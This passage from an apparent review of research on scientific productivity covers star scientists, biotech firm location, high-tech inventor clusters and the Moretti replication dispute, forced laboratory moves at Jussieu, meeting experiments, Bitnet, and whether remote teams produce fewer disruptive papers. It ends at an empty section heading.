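Agrawal and colleagues also examined what happened to evolutionary biology departments when a star left. The table gives their estimates from an analysis of both arrivals and departures that allows each department its own trend.

| | After a star arrived | After a star left |
|---|---|---|
| Department output, without the star's papers | +24% | −17% |
| Output per incumbent | +19% (could be due to chance) | −21% |
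| Quality of new recruits | +223% | −45% |

Incumbents suffered a clear loss of 21% when a star left, but the 19% gain when one arrived was estimated too imprecisely to be clear. The researchers suggest that established relationships with the departing star explain the difference. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so arrivals and departures may have similar effects.

Waldinger found no such loss among the German professors who stayed after 1933. One possible reason is that stars who choose to leave, unlike the dismissed professors, may leave because their department is getting worse. Their colleagues' output would then have fallen anyway. The two studies agree on recruitment, which also suffered after the dismissals.

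When a star moves, the new employer may gain less than the old one loses. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of financial analysts in which stars performed much worse after changing firms, although the decline was smaller for those who moved with former team members. A star's past record may therefore overstate how much they will produce in a new department.

When professors leave for industry, their universities' students may also lose out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin studied AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the founders had learned less about AI. The result resembles the loss among German doctoral students after 1933, but Gofman and Jin measured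 start-ups rather than research, and these professors chose to leave.

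## Star scientists and the location of biotechnology firms

Stars may also benefit companies near their universities. American biotechnology grew from almost nothing in 1975 to about 700 active firms in 1990. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1994; revised in the *American Economic Review*, 1998), Zucker, Darby and Brewer found that firms tended to appear when and where star scientists were publishing. Two of the researchers came to think that the firms had mostly paid for what they got, although the result looks like a spillover from universities to their neighbours.

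### Counting stars and firms

*Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) used GenBank, the database of genetic sequences, to identify star scientists. A scientist qualified by reporting more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990, or by writing at least 20 articles that reported such discoveries. Worldwide, 327 people qualified. The 1994 version listed 337, of whom 213 had first published from an American institution, mostly a university.

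A star counted as active in a given year if they had published at least three of these articles in the three years ending with that year. Only 134 of the 213 were ever active in the United States.

Zucker and colleagues then divided the country into 183 economic areas and counted the biotechnology firms founded in each area each year from 1976 to 1989. They found 751, including 511 new companies and 150 units of existing companies. For each area they also recorded employment, average pay, the number of universities with a top-rated department in a relevant field, the number of faculty with federal grants in those fields, and the number of venture capital firms. They stopped adding venture capital firms to the count after 1981, because a biotechnology boom could itself attract investors.

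They ran Poisson regressions, in which each factor multiplies the expected number of firms. In one set, they predicted how many firms started in an area each year. In another, they used conditions around 1980 to predict how many firms the area had in 1990, which makes it less likely that the results reflect firms attracting stars. The table shows coefficients from the 1994 version converted into percentages.

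| One more of these in an area | Firms founded per year | Firms in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Active star, until 1985 | +46% | +46% |
| Active star, from 1986 | +3% | – |
| University with a top-rated department | +29% | +234% |
| Faculty member with a federal grant | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Venture capital firm | −3% | −4% |

The yearly figures for stars apply to an area's first active star. Each additional star added less, and before 1986 the gain from another star fell to zero at about 12 stars. The average area had about four firms in 1990, so a 46% increase means roughly two more firms.

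When the researchers also accounted for firms founded before 1981, the effect of a top-rated university on the number of firms in 1990 disappeared, but each star was still associated with 35% more firms.

The negative result for venture capital surprised the researchers. When the regressions left out the measures of science, each additional venture capital firm was associated with about 2% more foundings a year, as other researchers would have expected. The association turned negative once the regressions included stars and universities. Areas rich in venture capital may have had fewer but larger firms, but the association was also negative for new units of existing companies, which venture capitalists do not usually finance. The regressions may have failed to separate the effects of venture capital, stars and universities, which cluster in the same places.

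### Knowledge that had to be learned at the bench

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer discovered the basic technique for recombinant DNA. At first, newcomers had to learn it from people who already used it. Zucker and colleagues call this "natural excludability", meaning that scientists could publish a discovery and still keep most of its commercial value, because few readers could do the work themselves.

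Until such know-how becomes common, the people who have it can earn far more than it cost them to learn. If they also want to keep their university posts, their firms need to be nearby. This would explain why location mattered even though the science was public. By contrast, any competent chemist could reproduce the breakthrough in high-temperature superconductors from the published method, so the theory predicts no similar clustering around the discoverers. The researchers did not test this prediction.

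Zucker and colleagues found signs that the technique spread slowly. Few articles reported gene sequences before 1977, and in the early years coauthors mostly came from the same institution. The odds that two coauthors shared an institution then fell by about 6% a year, after adjusting for team size and a few other factors. They think scientists were keeping valuable know-how in-house. Collaboration between institutions may also have become easier for other reasons, such as cheaper travel, so this evidence is only suggestive.

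The timing of firm foundings supports their account more directly. By the end of the 1980s, sequencing a gene had become routine and was no longer enough for a doctorate at a major university. Zucker and Darby (1996), in *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, estimate that stars' knowledge had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973. That period ended between 1983 and 1988, around the time when the presence of stars stopped predicting new firms.

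### Did firms pay for what they learned?

Engineers at a nearby firm might learn about a discovery from a seminar or a conversation in a bar. If they use it without paying, the firm has received a spillover, but if the firm gives the scientist shares worth as much as the knowledge, it has bought the knowledge on a market. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by counting star scientists and firms in each region, because firms locate near stars in both.

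Whether nearby firms pay for the benefit they get from stars matters to a government thinking of funding a university to recruit them. If the firms benefit for free, neither they nor the university will consider the full benefit, so a subsidy may be worthwhile. If firms pay the stars, the stars already have a reason to work with them.

To separate the two, Zucker and Darby looked for papers that university stars had coauthored with scientists at firms. Scientists told them that the coauthors of such papers had usually worked together in the lab and shared interests. The invented figures below show how the comparison works.

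| Firms | Near a star's university | Joint papers with a star | Products in development, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| C and D | Yes | No | 1 |
| E and F | No | No | 1 |

C and D gain nothing from being near the star, even though firms near the university average 3 products and the others average 1. Zucker and Darby report this pattern for California. Firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, but the whole advantage came from firms that had written papers with those stars. Joint papers also predicted more products on the market and faster employment growth.

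Interviews were consistent with this interpretation. The stars knew what their discoveries were worth and used them to start firms or to bargain with existing ones. They usually took shares as their reward, and the most successful made hundreds of millions of dollars.

In Japan, professors at national universities could not start firms on the side, and companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories. Joint work with stars seemed to help Japanese firms about as much as American ones, but the benefit was much less concentrated near the universities. This suggests that firms needed access to the star's laboratory more than they needed to be in the same city. Japan and the United States differed in many other ways, though, including how new firms raised money.

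Joint papers show that a firm had contact with a star, but not what it gave in return, so the firm may have learned much more than it paid for. Stars may also have chosen to work with the most promising firms. Nine of the ten most valuable new American biotechnology firms had published with stars by 1985, but that means little without the share among less successful firms. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong later accepted in *Commercializing Knowledge* that considerable spillovers are likely alongside these direct ties. The evidence that close contact mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence that firms paid for all the knowledge they gained.

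Work with firms did not seem to distract stars from research. They published more papers, and more highly cited ones, while they had ties to a firm than before or after. Zucker and Darby conclude that stars spent part of their gains on their own science. But because firms wanted the most productive stars, many stars may have formed ties just as their research was going especially well.

Stars may also have influenced one another. A star was more likely to publish with a firm for the first time if nearby stars who had already done so had become more productive. This could be a peer effect, in which scientists saw that commercial work had helped their neighbours' research. It could also mean that local firms had more money to offer everyone.

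### Regions that suited both stars and firms

Great universities recruited many of the stars, and the areas around those universities may have had skilled workers, good hospitals or wealthy investors that would have attracted biotechnology firms even without the stars. Unlike the study of evolutionary biology departments, Zucker and colleagues controlled for only some features of each area, not for every lasting difference between places. They also lacked a satisfactory measure of where drug companies were, although they thought these companies were among the most likely founders of biotechnology units.

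The definition of a star causes a less obvious problem. It counts discoveries up to 1990, so it selects people who turned out to be successful. If a local firm's money helped a scientist reach 41 sequences in 1988, the study treats that scientist as a star in 1979 too, provided they were already active. The firm would then look like a result of the scientist's stardom when it was partly a cause.

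A fixed regional advantage cannot easily explain why the link with stars faded after 1985. San Francisco still had its universities and investors after gene splicing became routine. But the fading may also reflect a change in where stars worked. By the end of the 1980s, fewer than half of the active stars worked at universities, and a star employed by an existing company is probably less likely to start a new one.

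The true margins of error may also be wider than the reported ones. A Poisson regression assumes a certain amount of random variation in the number of firms, and foundings may have been more clustered than that, for example if one successful firm inspired several others. Areas had about 14% fewer firms in 1990 for each active coauthor of the stars. Zucker and colleagues suggest that training these coauthors took up the stars' time, but they admit that the association was unstable.

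### Top inventors in large clusters

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) asked whether inventors produce more when many others in their field, whether or not they are stars, work in the same city. He followed 109,846 inventors using data on American patents from 1971 to 2007 that Zucker and Darby had helped compile. A cluster consists of the inventors in one field and one city. The ten largest clusters in computer science contained 69% of all American inventors in that field.

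His main equation relates the logarithm of an inventor's patents to the logarithm of the cluster's size, adjusting for lasting differences between inventors, firms and places. For the 10% of inventors with the most lifetime patents, the coefficient is 0.0676, so doubling a cluster's size raises patents per inventor by almost 5% (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048).

Inventors may move to a growing cluster just when their own work is taking off, so he also used a natural experiment in Rochester, New York. Kodak dominated high-tech work there until digital photography destroyed its film business. After 1996 the city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half. The productivity of Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography then fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors in other cities.

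Digital cameras did not directly threaten these inventors' own work, which makes the comparison more convincing than an ordinary correlation. But Kodak's decline also took customers, suppliers and income away from the city. The inventors' output might have fallen for those reasons even if they had never learned anything from Kodak's staff. Rochester is also only one city, and something else may have gone wrong there in the same years.

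### The challenge to the cluster results

In a comment on the article, Wiebe (2026) re-examined two of its other tests and found serious errors in both. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original, accepted the comment.

One test followed inventors who moved between cities. If clusters help, those who move to a much larger cluster should gain more than those who move to a slightly larger one. Wiebe found that the original regression did not use the change in cluster size from each move. When he used it, he found no effect. He notes that the data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect.

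The other test used growth in the number of inventors in other cities as an instrumental variable for the size of the local cluster. The computer code was supposed to calculate changes over time within each city, but nobody had sorted the data by city. For example, if Boston's figure rose from 40 to 44 but a row for Austin, with 20, came between the two, the code would record a rise of 24 for Boston instead of 4. With the rows in the right order, the results were no longer statistically significant.

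Wiebe still finds that top inventors in larger clusters obtain more patents, with a coefficient of 0.0588 in his corrected sample, but Moretti's article no longer shows convincingly that the clusters are the reason. Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists ten problems in all. None is specific to the Rochester comparison, though one is that the code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs.

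Wiebe also found no support for the claim that larger clusters produce better patents. The original code added 0.00001 to each citation count because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The logarithm of 0.00001 is about −11.5, so the first citation counted far more than any later one. When Wiebe used a Poisson regression, which avoids this problem, and corrected how the code divided credit among coauthors, doubling a cluster's size was associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent. He suggests that firms in large clusters may file more weak patents for use in lawsuits. Total output weighted by citations still rose with cluster size, but less than the number of patents did.

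For the other 90% of inventors, doubling the cluster's size was associated with about 2% fewer patents, mainly because of a negative relationship in the smallest clusters. Wiebe interprets this as crowding out. If that is right, an average for top inventors is a poor guide to how large clusters affect everyone else, but this estimate is also only a correlation.

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) comes closer to the question about stars. It estimates how the arrival of top inventors affects patenting by inventors already in the area, using state taxes to build its instrumental variables. Taxes can change where top inventors live regardless of how well local research is going. But a tax cut that attracts a top inventor may also encourage local inventors and their employers to do more research, and the method has to separate that effect from the newcomer's influence.

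## Experiments and forced moves that changed who sits near whom

Moretti's clusters were whole cities, where two inventors in the same field may never meet. A university deciding which corridor to put a star in needs evidence on much shorter distances. Several studies examine researchers who did not choose whom they were near. When strangers came into contact, a few more of them started working together, but it is much less clear that this led anyone to produce more or better research.

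### Asbestos removal on a Paris campus

The Jussieu campus in Paris contained asbestos throughout. After a 1996 report on the cancer risk, the French government banned the material from public buildings, and a separate public body took charge of cleaning the campus. From 1997 it moved laboratories out in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for their preferences. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to study how neighbours affect joint research.

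Catalini matched 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 to the laboratories that wrote them. He counted two laboratories as co-located if they were in the same tower or connecting building. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories together and separated 248. He used difference-in-differences and adjusted for lasting differences between pairs.

After two laboratories became neighbours, their chance of publishing together in a given year rose by 1.46 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.5). The increase was about three and a half times the average chance for all pairs (0.4%). In a Poisson regression, new neighbours wrote about two and a half times as many joint papers as before.

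The effect on the campus as a whole was small because joint papers between laboratories were rare. Even if all 383 pairs had been neighbours at once, they would have written only about eight more joint papers a year, on a campus that published almost 1,300.

The moves were not random, so an influential laboratory might have lobbied for a place beside a partner it had already chosen. If so, joint work should have started to rise before the move. Catalini found no such rise, and joint work increased only two or more years after the move.

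Before the moves, neighbouring laboratories were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as distant ones. During the moves, this advantage shrank to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap probably came from sorting, since the university had placed related fields close together. New neighbours also took years to start working together, while some separated laboratories kept collaborating.

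### Finding a partner or working with one

Catalini considers two ways in which distance might hinder joint work. Search costs are the time and effort it takes to find someone worth working with. Execution costs are the costs of carrying out a joint project, such as holding meetings and explaining complicated results. Separating two laboratories should do little harm if search costs are the main obstacle, because their members already know each other, but it should undo any gains from proximity if execution costs matter more.

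Separating laboratories had no clear effect on how many papers they wrote together, and Catalini takes this as evidence for search costs. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large drop. In the Poisson regression, separated laboratories wrote 36% fewer joint papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% fewer to 18% more.

He also split the pairs by how similar their keywords had been before the moves. Laboratories on similar topics read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so they probably already know about each other. The table shows how much the yearly chance of a joint paper changed.

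| Topics before the moves | Became neighbours | Standard error | Separated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar | +1.8 points | 0.9 | +2.4 points | 1.9 |
| More similar | +0.6 points | 1.3 | −2.0 points | 1.1 |

The pattern fits the search-cost explanation, since only the less similar pairs showed a weakly significant gain from becoming neighbours, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The fall among similar pairs after separation, also weakly significant, suggests that execution costs matter too. Some projects between laboratories in related fields may be worth doing only if the partners are next door.

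Clancy, who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, uses the Jussieu moves to argue that being physically close matters for starting a relationship but much less for keeping it going. Because coauthors already have a relationship, this would help explain why a star's coauthors in other cities lost at least as much after the star's death as those at the same institution.

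### Better papers and more similar research

Proximity may still improve the work partners do together. In years when a pair published together, new neighbours wrote 0.43 more papers in the most-cited quarter of their fields and 0.39 fewer in the quarter below it, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Separated pairs wrote 0.34 fewer papers in the top quarter. Catalini thinks that when meetings are easy, partners put more effort into their best ideas. They may also pursue weaker ideas they would otherwise have dropped, but the evidence for that is less clear, partly because failed projects never become papers.

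The gain at the top came mainly from laboratories with less similar topics. After two such laboratories became neighbours, their most-cited joint paper of the year received about 40 more citations, and after they were separated it received about 36 fewer. Unfamiliar combinations of ideas may be riskier but more valuable when they succeed. This evidence comes from only 529 cases in which such a pair published together, and Catalini calls it suggestive.

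New neighbours also influenced what each laboratory worked on. Five or more years after a move made two laboratories neighbours, the papers they wrote separately had become about 20% more similar in the literature they cited. Each was also more likely to publish in journals that were new to it but familiar to its neighbour. The work of laboratories that were separated became less similar. A new neighbour can therefore bring unfamiliar ideas, but the longer two laboratories stay together, the fewer new ideas they have to exchange. Catalini points out that separation may lead to more original combinations of ideas later.

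### Ninety minutes in the same room

An experiment at Harvard Medical School randomized scientists' contacts. The school was offering up to $800,000 for projects that applied advanced medical imaging to patients' needs, and anyone who wanted to apply had to attend an evening event in early 2012. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. Half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then the two groups swapped.

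The researchers then counted the pairs that applied for a grant together about five weeks later. Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room applied together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, but the numbers are small. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would be expected if sharing a room had no effect.

The estimate is also imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but their main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval should include zero.

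All participants received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could read the same ideas. If the effect is real, reading about a possible partner does not replace meeting them. The effect also appeared among people who already worked within a few miles of each other and could find one another in an online directory.

The whole increase came from people who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers published.

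| | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

Results for subgroups this small can easily change. A 2012 draft, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, reported that the effect was also greater for previous coauthors and for pairs that included a woman, but neither difference was statistically significant in the published article.

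### The same scientists six years later

A joint grant application is only a plan to work together. To find out whether the meetings led to research, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked what 306 of the same scientists published from 2013 to 2018. Electronic badges had recorded when these scientists stood face to face with someone for at least a minute.

On average, being in the same room made no detectable difference to how many papers two people later wrote together. The estimate is a fall of 0.007 joint papers per pair, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.035 to +0.021. The average pair wrote 0.031 papers together, so the interval allows for an increase of up to about two thirds.

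Lane and colleagues emphasise a gain of 1.2 joint papers among pairs who talked and whose clinical areas partly overlapped. These made up 1.9% of all pairs. Two people's areas could partly overlap only if at least one of them had proposed a project spanning two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and only about 4% of proposals spanned two areas. The result therefore depends on the projects of fewer than 20 people, and its confidence interval runs from −0.2 to +2.6.

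People who approach each other may already have more in common, so the researchers used the room assignment as an instrumental variable. Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of talking by about 13 percentage points. Because the method attributes the entire difference between rooms to those extra conversations, it multiplies the difference, and any error in it, by about eight. It also assumes that a shared room matters only through recorded conversations, although people could have learned something just by reading a poster.

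Among people in the same clinical area, the method implies that talking changed the number of times a pair cited each other from 0.9 to −2.2, which is impossible. The simpler comparison between rooms is easier to believe. Pairs in the same area who had shared a room cited each other about 0.4 fewer times than those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists who discover a close rival become reluctant to credit that person.

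They also found signs that people learned from one another. Among pairs whose earlier papers shared between 3 and 11 subject keywords, talking raised the share of later keywords drawn from the partner's earlier work, from about 4% to 8%. That is about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper has. Pairs with more or fewer keywords in common showed no clear change.

### A conference that a hurricane cancelled

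In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting after participants had signed up. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin studied 17,467 academics and, using difference-in-differences, estimated that the cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write an article with someone else who had planned to attend.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers calculated that the participants should have written 624 joint papers, but they published only 548, according to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*. The loss was greatest among people who worked on closely related topics at distant institutions. This is consistent with search costs, since such people have good reason to work together but rarely meet.

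Partnerships formed at conferences that did take place produced more successful papers, especially when the partners were new to each other or worked at different institutions. Campos and colleagues suggested in a 2017 summary that conferences help people find better-suited coauthors. But this part of the evidence is only a correlation, and able researchers may be more likely to attend conferences and make contacts there.

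The cancellation is good evidence that brief meetings matter, because the storm had nothing to do with anyone's research. But besides introducing strangers, a conference gives existing partners a place to meet and a deadline for finishing a draft, so search costs may explain only part of the 16% drop. Some participants may have written papers with other people instead.

### Start-ups within 20 metres of each other

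Colleagues who work on different floors of the same building may go years without speaking. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) measured the effect of distance inside a five-storey building, one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States. It housed 251 start-ups between August 2014 and January 2017.

The researchers describe the assignment of offices as exogenous, meaning that it did not depend on which neighbours a start-up wanted. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the stronger claim that it was random. If a start-up takes whatever room is free, it does not choose its neighbours, but its room is not assigned by lottery either.

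Start-ups were more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. The effect faded quickly with distance, and start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than those on different floors.

Social contact seems to be the main reason. Close neighbours were more likely to attend the building's social events together. The working paper *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* reports that the most knowledge passed between dissimilar start-ups that socialised. Start-ups also performed better when their neighbours were neither too similar nor too different, but only if they socialised.

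These were companies, not research groups, and choosing a web tool is far simpler than learning a scientific technique. A founder can hear about a tool and install it the same afternoon. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the knowledge that travels only very short distances is the kind that helps people choose among many available technologies. A scientist who needs a particular skill has a stronger reason than a founder choosing a tool to walk to another building or make a phone call.

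### How close, and how similar?

The 20-metre limit should therefore not be treated as a rule for laboratories. The Jussieu results still suggest that short distances matter in science, since the average pair of laboratories there was only about 170 metres apart. Where the data recorded floors, the effect was about twice as large for laboratories that shared a floor as well as a building. Within the Harvard rooms, however, having neighbouring posters made no difference, probably because everyone spent half the session walking around.

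The studies disagree about whether people need to share a topic to benefit from meeting.

| Study | Kind of contact | Pairs with the largest apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini | Years in the same building | Less similar topics |
| Boudreau and colleagues | 90 minutes in one room | Same clinical area |
| Lane and colleagues | The same 90 minutes, after six years | Partly overlapping clinical areas |
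| Campos and colleagues | A whole conference | Closely related topics, distant institutions |
| Roche and colleagues | Offices within 20 metres | Dissimilar start-ups that socialised |

Time may explain part of the disagreement. Two people from the same specialty can plan a grant application within five weeks, while people from different fields may need years to understand how they can help each other. "Similar" also means something different in each study. Everyone at the Harvard event wanted to work on medical imaging, so two people from different clinical areas there may have had more in common than many pairs of laboratories at Jussieu, where the fields ranged from mathematics to biology.

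Researchers have used search costs to explain opposite results. Catalini argues that proximity should help most where people are least likely to know each other, and finds the largest effect among dissimilar laboratories. Boudreau and colleagues find the largest effect among people in the same clinical area, who should have had an easier time finding each other, and also consider this consistent with search costs. Because the explanation fits both results, it cannot help a university decide whom to seat together. In the French contest for economics professors, newcomers raised only the output of colleagues in their own field. This favours seating people by topic, but the study measured papers rather than new partnerships.

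### Joint papers and total output

Joint papers can increase without an increase in research. Suppose two laboratories each write 10 papers a year on their own. They become neighbours, and each gives up one of its own papers to write one together. Each laboratory can still list 10 papers, but the two now produce 19 different papers instead of 20. The change benefits science only if the joint paper is worth more than the two it replaced.

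Some replacement of this kind probably happened at Jussieu. While a laboratory was away from its original location, neighbours' share of its contacts on campus rose by about 1.6 percentage points, but the share of more distant laboratories fell by about 3.7. Work within single laboratories therefore became a larger part of the total. Catalini suggests that the moves gave many laboratories worse neighbours than they would have chosen. The laboratories published more papers overall in those years, but he does not attribute this to their new neighbours, because the laboratories' facilities and kind of research may also have changed.

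At Harvard, participants spent about 600 hours in breakout rooms, which produced roughly eight extra partnerships on grant applications. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from people who had shared a room and people who had not. The event had other purposes, such as teaching clinicians about new imaging tools, but Boudreau and colleagues decline to say whether such meetings make scientists more productive after accounting for the time they take.

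None of the five studies estimated the effect of being near a star, though the economist Robert Solow believed that working near one had changed his career. As a young man he expected to work on statistics and probability models, but his office was next to Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards mainstream economics. Both later won the Nobel prize. The change Solow described was in what he worked on, as it was for neighbouring laboratories at Jussieu, so counting his papers would not have detected it.

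## Whether the internet and remote work have replaced proximity

Solow and Samuelson had neighbouring offices long before economists had email. Researchers can now exchange drafts in seconds and talk by video, so an office next to a star's may be less useful than it was then. That seems true for some kinds of work, but people who are still learning continue to gain from having colleagues nearby.

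### The fading advantage of elite departments

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, followed 3,262 economics and finance professors who had worked at one of 25 top universities at some point between 1970 and 2001. They measured output in pages, divided each article's pages among its authors and weighted them by the journal's citations per page. A 20-page article by two authors in *Econometrica* in the 1970s counted as about 7 pages for each of them, because that journal had 71% as many citations per page as the *American Economic Review*. They also estimated when each article was written, so that a university did not get credit for work a professor had done elsewhere.

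Because some professors changed jobs, researchers could separate a university's effect on output from the ability of its staff. In the 1970s, when an economist moved into a top-five university from outside the top five, their output rose by 1.68 pages a year, or 60% of the average of 2.79. By the 1990s this gain had almost disappeared.

| Effect on professors' output | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
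| Economics, positive | 17 | 2 |
| Economics, negative | 5 | 9 |
| Finance, positive | 16 | 4 |
| Finance, negative | 3 | 7 |

Elite universities may hire people whose careers are just taking off, which would make the university look responsible for their success. Kim and colleagues found that professors' output after a move did not fit this or similar explanations. Their results also changed little when they predicted moves from factors such as age and distance from the professor's undergraduate college.

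Professors with productive colleagues tended to produce more research themselves in the 1970s, but not in the 1990s. Kim and colleagues suggest that better communication explains the change. About 32% of articles by professors at the top 25 universities had a coauthor at a less prestigious university in the early 1970s, and 61% did by 2004. Even so, the gap in average output between the top 25 and other universities grew. Elite departments still attracted the most productive people but no longer seemed to make them more productive.

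The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Kim and colleagues did not compare professors who had internet access with those who did not, and the advantage was already weakening in the 1980s, before the World Wide Web. Cheaper flights and phone calls may have contributed. More seriously, Waldinger found no local effect among German professors in the 1930s, before the internet, so slow communication alone is not enough to make local colleagues valuable. American economists in the 1970s may have relied on their departments for help that German scientists got elsewhere, or the 1970s estimates may still partly reflect sorting.

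### Which universities gained from Bitnet

Bitnet, an early computer network that let academics send email and transfer files, provides a more direct test because universities joined it at different times. It connected 3 American universities in 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 universities whose researchers published in seven electrical engineering journals. They used difference-in-differences to compare pairs in which both universities had joined with pairs in which at least one had not.

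Once both universities in a pair had joined Bitnet, their chance of publishing together in a given year rose by about 40%. Such papers were rare, so this meant only about seven more collaborating pairs a year for every 10,000 connected pairs. Collaboration did not rise before both had joined, even when one already had. This makes it less likely that universities joined Bitnet and collaborated more simply because they were improving.

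Middle-ranked universities gained the most. Their chance of publishing with a top-ranked university rose by 133%, and they were the only group whose total output in these journals increased. The journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so the study can't show whether Bitnet increased research overall.

Among pairs of top and middle-ranked universities, the increase was several times larger for those within 100 kilometres of each other, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. If email had simply replaced meetings, distant partners should have benefited most. Agrawal and Goldfarb, who reported the same pattern in the version published in 2008, suggest that email is more useful to people who can also meet.

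### Do remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs?

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and found that the average distance between coauthors had grown from about 100 to nearly 1,000 kilometres. Teams spread over two or more cities were less likely to write disruptive papers than teams in one city.

They measured disruption with the same kind of index that Azoulay and colleagues used for newcomers to a dead star's field. The score is

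D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If *a* = 10, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4, then D = 4/20 = 0.2. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA by Watson and Crick scores 0.96, because later authors cited it without citing the work it built on. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

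The share of papers with a score above zero was 28% for coauthors in the same place and 22% for those more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. After adjusting for field, period, team size, lasting differences between authors and other factors, Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap, 20.4% against 19.5%. Remote teams' papers had more citations on average, however.

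Even this small penalty may partly come from how the index is calculated. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) explains that scores drift downwards as reference lists grow. If a longer list in the example above raised *c* from 4 to 24, D would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 although the paper was no less original. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem because they check only whether D is above zero, which does not depend on *c*. But a longer list also makes it more likely that a later paper will cite at least one of the references. If this moved three papers from *a* to *b* in the example, the score would become negative.

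An influential study had found that small teams were more disruptive than large ones. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found that large teams cite more references, and that the result reversed when they compared each paper with one reference at a time. They studied team size rather than distance, but the same bias would affect measures of remote teams' disruptiveness if those teams also cite more references.

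Missing data cause a different error. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) notes that papers with no recorded references automatically get the highest score, and that older records have more of these gaps. Older teams were also more local, which would make local teams look more disruptive in the raw comparison. Adjusting for period should remove much of this bias. Lin and colleagues also found a penalty when they counted papers that introduced new scientific concepts, a measure that does not use reference lists, so the penalty may be real, though it is small.

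### Who thinks of the idea

Lin and colleagues also examined 89,575 statements in which authors described what each of them contributed. The table compares the same scientists in local and remote teams.

| Chance that the scientist helped to | Local team | Remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| Write the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyse the data | 58% | 50% |
| Perform the experiments | 42% | 43% |

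In remote teams, the chance that two coauthors both helped conceive the research fell from 33% when they had similar citation counts to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In local teams, it stayed at about 34% whatever the difference in citations. Lin and colleagues conclude that working in the same place gives newcomers a larger part in developing ideas.

Distance may not be the cause, because teams often choose their distant members for a particular skill. If a group in Boston asks a laboratory in Zurich to run one test, the Zurich scientists contribute only technical work, but they might not have had a larger role even if they had been in Boston. Lin and colleagues also note that local pairs with very different citation counts may often be students and their advisers, who would develop ideas together because one is training the other.

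Brucks and Levav (2022) avoided this problem by giving people the same task in person or by video, and found that those on video came up with fewer creative ideas. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) note in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* that the pairs on video also went back and forth in conversation much less often. This is better evidence that the medium itself matters, though a short task is very different from a research project in which partners can return to an idea for months.

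Being nearby may matter most for ideas from outside a researcher's own topic. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, asked authors how much the works they had cited had influenced them. Works by people at the same institution had more influence, especially when the subject was far from the author's own. Part of this difference may arise from how people choose references. A chemist who cites a historian at the same university probably does so because a conversation with the historian was useful, and the many unhelpful conversations don't lead to citations.

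### Has the penalty disappeared since 2010?

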